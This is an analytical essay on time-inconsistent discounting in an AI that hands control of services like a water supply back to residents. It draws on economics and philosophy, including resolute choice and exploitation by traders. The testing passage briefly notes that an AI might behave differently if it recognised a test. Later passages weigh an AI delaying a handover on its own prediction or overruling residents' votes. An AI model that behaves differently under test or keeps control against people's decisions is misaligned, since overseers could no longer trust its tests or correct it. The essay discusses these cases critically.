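The main benefit of sophistication is that the AI can reliably forecast its own conduct. Suppose a strike prevents the handover in period 0, and residents ask in period 1 when they will get control. A sophisticated AI would answer "in period 2" and keep its word, so the residents could train staff for the right date. Lesmana and Pun similarly argue that an agent acting for people in a changing environment should keep its plan open to review, and that a consistent plan survives the review. They add that consistency protects only against changes in the agent's own judgement, not against surprises from outside.

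The AI's forecasts are only as good as its knowledge of its later weights. Lattimore and Hutter's equilibrium requires the planner to know its weights at every future date. If developers change the weights without warning, the AI will have announced plans that its later self rejects. Underestimating the bias can be as bad as naivety, but Kleinberg and colleagues show that a planner that overestimates it keeps its total cost within a fixed limit. If it expects to give later costs a weight of 0.4 but will use 0.5, its total cost is at most 2.5 times the lowest possible. An AI with that mistaken belief would hand over in period 1 of the example, so people would lose 10 points, which is much better than the AI never handing over.

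Supervisors shouldn't assume that a capable AI is sophisticated. Tyson complains that economists made sophistication their standard assumption largely by calling it standard, with little argument about whether it fitted the people they studied. Lamont and colleagues' test for inconsistent actions won't settle whether an AI is sophisticated. A sophisticated agent would always pass, because it never adopts a plan that it won't follow.

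Testers could learn more by simulating the choice with and without a deadline after period 1. An AI with equal weights hands over in period 0 in both cases. A naive AI hands over in period 1 if there is a deadline and never if there isn't. A sophisticated AI hands over in period 1 if there is a deadline and in period 0 if there isn't. An AI that recognised the test might behave differently, though.

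The same foresight gives the AI a reason to constrain its later self. In the handover example, doing so would delay the handover by one period. The power measure can add a second reason, even with exponential weights. If the softened AI locked in a handover for period 1, that commitment alone would raise the resident's capability from 0.52 to 0.81. The gain is real if the resident can use the certainty, but the AI would be choosing the date. Supervisors who want reliable forecasts should therefore let the AI announce its plans freely, but require it to get their approval before making any plan binding.

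## Whether the later judgement should count

A naive planner acts on its later judgements, a precommitted planner overrides them, and a sophisticated planner plans around them. The best response depends partly on whether the later judgement is a mistake. In the Tuesday choice, the AI calculates correctly on both days, so any mistake must be in the weights. The usual argument against such weights is that other people could exploit an AI that has them.

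### The exploitation argument

Suppose an AI weights points it will receive in t days by 1/(1 + t), and on Monday it has a contract for 16 points on Tuesday. A trader offers to replace it with a contract for 30 points on Wednesday, for a fee of 1 point. The AI values the contracts at 8 and 10, so it pays. On Tuesday, the trader offers to reverse the exchange for half a point. The 16 points are now worth 16 and the 30 points are worth 15, so the AI pays again. It now has its original contract back and has lost 1.5 points.

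The argument that this makes the weights irrational has four premises:

1. On each day, the AI will pay a small fee for an exchange that it prefers by that day's weights.
2. On Monday, it judges the first exchange as if it will keep the 30 points.
3. The trader can offer both exchanges, and the AI can't bind itself to refuse the second.
4. A planner that predictably pays for nothing is irrational.

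The second premise is false for a sophisticated planner. Such a planner knows on Monday that it would exchange back on Tuesday, so it values the first exchange at 16/2 − 1 − 0.5/2 = 6.75. Keeping its contract is worth 8, so it refuses the exchange, and the trader has nothing to reverse on Tuesday.

A cleverer trader can still exploit a sophisticated planner by making an offer on Tuesday that doesn't depend on what happened on Monday. Suppose the AI expects 16 points on Tuesday and 30 on Wednesday. On Monday, the trader offers another 30 points on Wednesday for Tuesday's 16. On Tuesday, the trader will offer 15.5 points immediately for 30 of Wednesday's points, whatever the AI did on Monday.

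| Offers accepted | Points on Tuesday | Points on Wednesday | Value on Monday | Value on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 16 | 30 | 18 | 31 |
| Monday's only | 0 | 60 | 20 | 30 |
| Tuesday's only | 31.5 | 0 | 15.75 | 31.5 |
| Both | 15.5 | 30 | 17.75 | 30.5 |

On Tuesday, the AI will accept the second offer whatever it did on Monday. It foresees this on Monday, so it has to choose between 15.75 and 17.75, and it accepts the first offer too. It ends up with half a point less than if it had refused both, which is worse by either day's weights. An AI with exponential weights would never accept both offers, because it would accept the first only if d were above 0.53 and the second only if d were below 0.52.

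Competition limits this kind of exploitation. In the example, a rival trader could offer 15.8 points on Tuesday, and others could go higher until nobody made a profit. *Safety in Markets* (Yariv and Laibson, 2004) shows that in competitive markets without transaction costs, a sequence of trades that leaves someone strictly worse off is almost always impossible. With transaction costs, the paper finds such a sequence plausible only if people misjudge their own future behaviour. But an AI that runs a city's water supply might have only one contractor to deal with, and then accurate foresight would not be enough to protect it.

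### Disagreeing with a later self

The table has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma, with the AI on Monday and the AI on Tuesday as the two prisoners. Each prisoner does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do.

In *Time-Slice Rationality*, Hedden uses this comparison to reject the fourth premise. Two rational people can predictably reach an outcome that both dislike. Hedden argues that the same can happen to one person at two times, so calling the result irrational assumes what the argument has to prove. On his view, what someone should believe now doesn't depend directly on what they believed earlier, and their beliefs about their own past or future attitudes have no more authority than their beliefs about other people's.

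Hedden argues partly from a thought experiment in which a machine scans a traveller in New York, destroys her body and builds exact copies in Los Angeles and San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether either copy is the same person as the traveller. Hedden thinks we can tell what each copy should believe without settling that question, because only the copy's evidence matters. His paper is about beliefs, so applying his view to preferences is a further step, but it is a natural one for AI systems because developers copy and restore them all the time.

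Miller and Yampolskiy apply similar reasoning to preferences. Economists call an agent rational if it can rank all its options in a consistent order and picks the one it ranks highest. The AI does this on both days, and the definition doesn't require the two rankings to match. But Miller and Yampolskiy also argue that the AI on Monday can't accept Tuesday's ranking. Its objective already determines how much Tuesday and Wednesday matter, and if it preferred a different answer, that answer would already be part of its objective. So both rankings are coherent, and neither has authority over the other.

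Callender (2018), in *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting*, also concludes that non-exponential weights are often rational, after setting out what he considers the best case against them. These philosophers seem right that the AI makes no mistake on either day. But developers have to judge the whole system, and the residents lose half a point whichever day's AI is responsible. If a company's two managers kept undoing each other's work, the owners would have good reason to change the managers' instructions, even if both were rational.

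*The Revealed Preference Theory of Changing Tastes* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2005) offers a way to avoid the conflict between selves. It considers someone who locks up savings to avoid spending them next year. Two accounts fit this person's choices. In the first, the person has a separate self for each year, and the lock helps one self and hurts the other, so nobody can say whether the person is better off. In the second, the person ranks the options the same way in both years but finds the temptation to spend too hard to resist, so the lock makes them better off in both years.

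The second account doesn't fit the AI in the Tuesday choice. Its formula ranks the 16 points higher, so it isn't struggling to resist them. Temptation still matters if developers take the weights from human behaviour, because people who see their own impatience as a weakness probably wouldn't want an AI to copy it.

### Which date's preferences should rule

Economists often leave such questions to the person concerned, a principle called consumer sovereignty. Strotz ended his paper by arguing that the principle has no meaning here, because "the individual over time is an infinity of individuals". He asked whether a man should be free to sell himself into bondage for an immediate pleasure. He also asked what to do when someone who set up an irrevocable trust later tries to revoke it, since that person is supposedly sovereign at both dates.

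Letting the state decide doesn't settle how to weight different dates, because the state also needs some basis for choosing the weights. Strotz mentions a proposal by Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and economist, to count all dates equally. Strotz objects that this becomes meaningless when endless generations must share a limited stock, presumably because an equal share for each would be nothing.

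Strotz's practical answer was to trust judgements made well in advance, which worked when the AI in the handover example committed itself one period early. But an earlier judgement isn't always wiser. The AI that served five people after a disaster approved a gamble in advance and rejected it when the choice was near, and the later judgement was the more cautious one. Strotz thought the ethical issues "basically unanswered if not unanswerable".

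### Keeping a plan because one adopted it

An agent could also keep to a plan simply because it adopted the plan, without any lock, penalty or change of weights. The philosopher Edward McClennen called this resolute choice. On Tuesday, a resolute AI would still rank the 16 points higher, but it would wait.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) explains the reasoning. McClennen and David Gauthier hold that a rational agent follows whichever way of deliberating serves it best overall, even when this requires an action it would otherwise reject. Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle shows a surprising consequence of this view. A billionaire will pay you $1 million if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin will make you ill for a day, and the money arrives before you have to drink it, so by then you have no reason to go through with it. If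 you know this at midnight, you probably can't form the intention. A resolute person can form it and gets the million, but then has to drink the toxin for no further benefit, which many philosophers find absurd.

Gauthier's version includes a test. Before acting on a resolution, the agent asks whether it would have done better if it had never made one. If so, it is free to drop the resolution. The results differ between the examples in this discussion:

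- In the Tuesday choice, keeping the resolution is worth 15 on Tuesday. Without it, the AI would have taken the 16 points, so it may drop the resolution.
- In the handover example, suppose the AI resolves to hand over in period 1. When that period comes, doing so is worth 6. Without the resolution, a sophisticated AI would have handed over in period 0, which it would now value at 16 even if it counted the past cost in full. So it may drop the resolution, and if it foresees this, it hands over in period 0 after all.
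- In the reserve example, a sophisticated AI releases 3 points at once instead of waiting for 13. Suppose it resolves to wait. In the third period, waiting is worth 6.5 and releasing the reserve is worth 8. But without the resolution it would have had only 3, so it waits, and people get all 13 points.

Resoluteness could therefore prevent one of the worst failures of sophisticated planning, which is to spend a reserve too early.

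*Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality (2017)* argues that Gauthier's reasoning fails when preferences change. A common worry is that a resolute agent obeys the "dead hand of the past", since an old plan isn't in itself a reason to act now. The paper adds that the best way of deliberating depends on the agent's preferences. In the third period of the reserve example, the AI's current weights favour a way of deliberating that releases the 8 points now. Only its earlier weights favour waiting, and Gauthier's reasoning can't explain why those should decide.

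The paper also points out that a stable standard behind the changing preferences can directly justify keeping the plan, which makes resoluteness unnecessary. For an AI, the wishes of the people it serves may be such a standard. If they want the reserve to last until the fourth period, the AI has a reason to wait, whatever its weights imply in the third.

An announced plan can also create new reasons to keep it. Suppose the residents have trained staff for a handover in period 1, and a delay would waste that work. In the handover example, the AI prefers waiting by only 2 points, so if the wasted work would reduce people's power in that period by more than 2 points, the AI will keep its promise when it judges by its current weights. It has to include this loss in its world model, but it doesn't need to be resolute.

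### Revisions by people and revisions by the clock

Strotz's consumer has a claim to have their judgement count at both dates because they live with the results. An AI that manages human power has no obvious claim like this. Heitzig and Potham describe the robot's discount factor as one of several "normative parameters", and their robot receives no rewards of its own from the world. The weights express someone's judgement about how much people's power should count at different dates. That judgement belongs to the designers or, preferably, to the people affected. Nobody has made a new judgement if the AI's ranking changes on Tuesday only because it restarts the weights.

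Suppose period 1 of the handover example arrives and the AI still has control. If the residents have voted to wait another period to avoid disruption, the AI should accept the delay, even though its original weights favour a handover. If they have said nothing new, but the AI has restarted its weights and now prefers to wait, it should hand over.

Testers can tell the two apart by changing only the AI's clock, as before, provided that they also keep all human instructions fixed.

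An AI might also delay without asking the residents because it predicts that they would now prefer to wait. This is risky, since a model of the residents that gives them the AI's own weights would always predict that they prefer delay. The AI should ask them first, and keep to the plan if they don't answer.

People can also revise their own judgements merely because time has passed. In *Collective Dynamic Choice*, Jackson and Yariv prove that when members of a group differ in patience, any efficient way of combining their preferences is time-inconsistent unless one member dictates the result. Millner and Heal's method is consistent only because it shifts influence towards the patient members. In Jackson and Yariv's experiments, three quarters of the people who chose on behalf of a group favoured the present, and fewer than 2 percent were time-consistent. An AI that obeyed only consistent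 instructions would therefore ignore almost everyone.

It is better for the AI to accept inconsistent revisions from people, because they bear the consequences and can argue with one another about what to change. Choices that prevent later revisions may have to be exceptions. Strotz compared selling oneself into bondage with a society that votes itself into a dictatorship, and noted that courts have refused to enforce many contracts of the first kind. If residents voted to give up control of the water supply for good, they would be deciding for everyone who lived there later. An AI meant to protect human power has a reason to object. But an AI that could overrule votes would itself threaten that power, so it would be safer to let courts and constitutions set the limits.

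### Priority for people now alive

The best argument for restarting the weights is that people alive at a given time have a special claim on the AI, because they live under its decisions and can object to them. If developers fixed the weights for good in 2026, someone born in 2040 would count for less throughout their life just because those years were far away when the AI started. Restarting the weights gives each generation its turn to count for more. On this view, a reversal in 2045 may be legitimate, just as a new parliament may legitimately repeal an old law.

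But weighting periods by date is a crude way to prioritize living people, because most people alive in one period are still alive in the next. In the handover example, the AI halves the weight of later periods even though they affect mostly the same residents. Suppose it instead gave half weight only to people who weren't yet born in period 0, and that their share of residents rose by 1 percentage point each period. The weights on the next five periods would then be 0.995, 0.99, 0.985, 0.98 and 0.975. Handing over at once would be worth 35.3 points and waiting one period 25.4, so the AI would hand over immediately. The original reversal therefore makes living people wait for power they could already have, instead of protecting them.

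Giving unborn people half weight could still cause reversals over several decades, because people would gain full weight at birth. These reversals would at least reflect the claims of particular people, and not just a change in the date.

Some philosophers, known as time neutralists, deny that it is rational to discount by distance in time, and they weight all times equally. Greene, in *‘Pure’ Time Preferences Are Irrelevant to the Debate over Time Bias*, accepts that if such discounting is rational at all, it needn't be exponential. For human power, equal weights would mean that losing a choice in 2060 is as bad as losing it today. They would also prevent reversals, but they would violate Heitzig and Potham's impatience axiom.

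An AI that weights all periods equally can also take too much power from people now alive. If it adds up power over 1,000 periods, it will take 9,000 points from people in the first period to give 10 points to people in each of the others. Favouring the present would prevent this, but so would a high value of Heitzig and Potham's parameter η, which makes very low power in any period count heavily. A high η protects whoever would be worst off, whether they live now or in 900 periods, and it doesn't cause reversals by itself.

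If people still want to favour the living, they could tie the weights to calendar dates and review them every ten years, for example. Each generation would then get its turn by choosing new weights, and the AI would keep to its plans between reviews.
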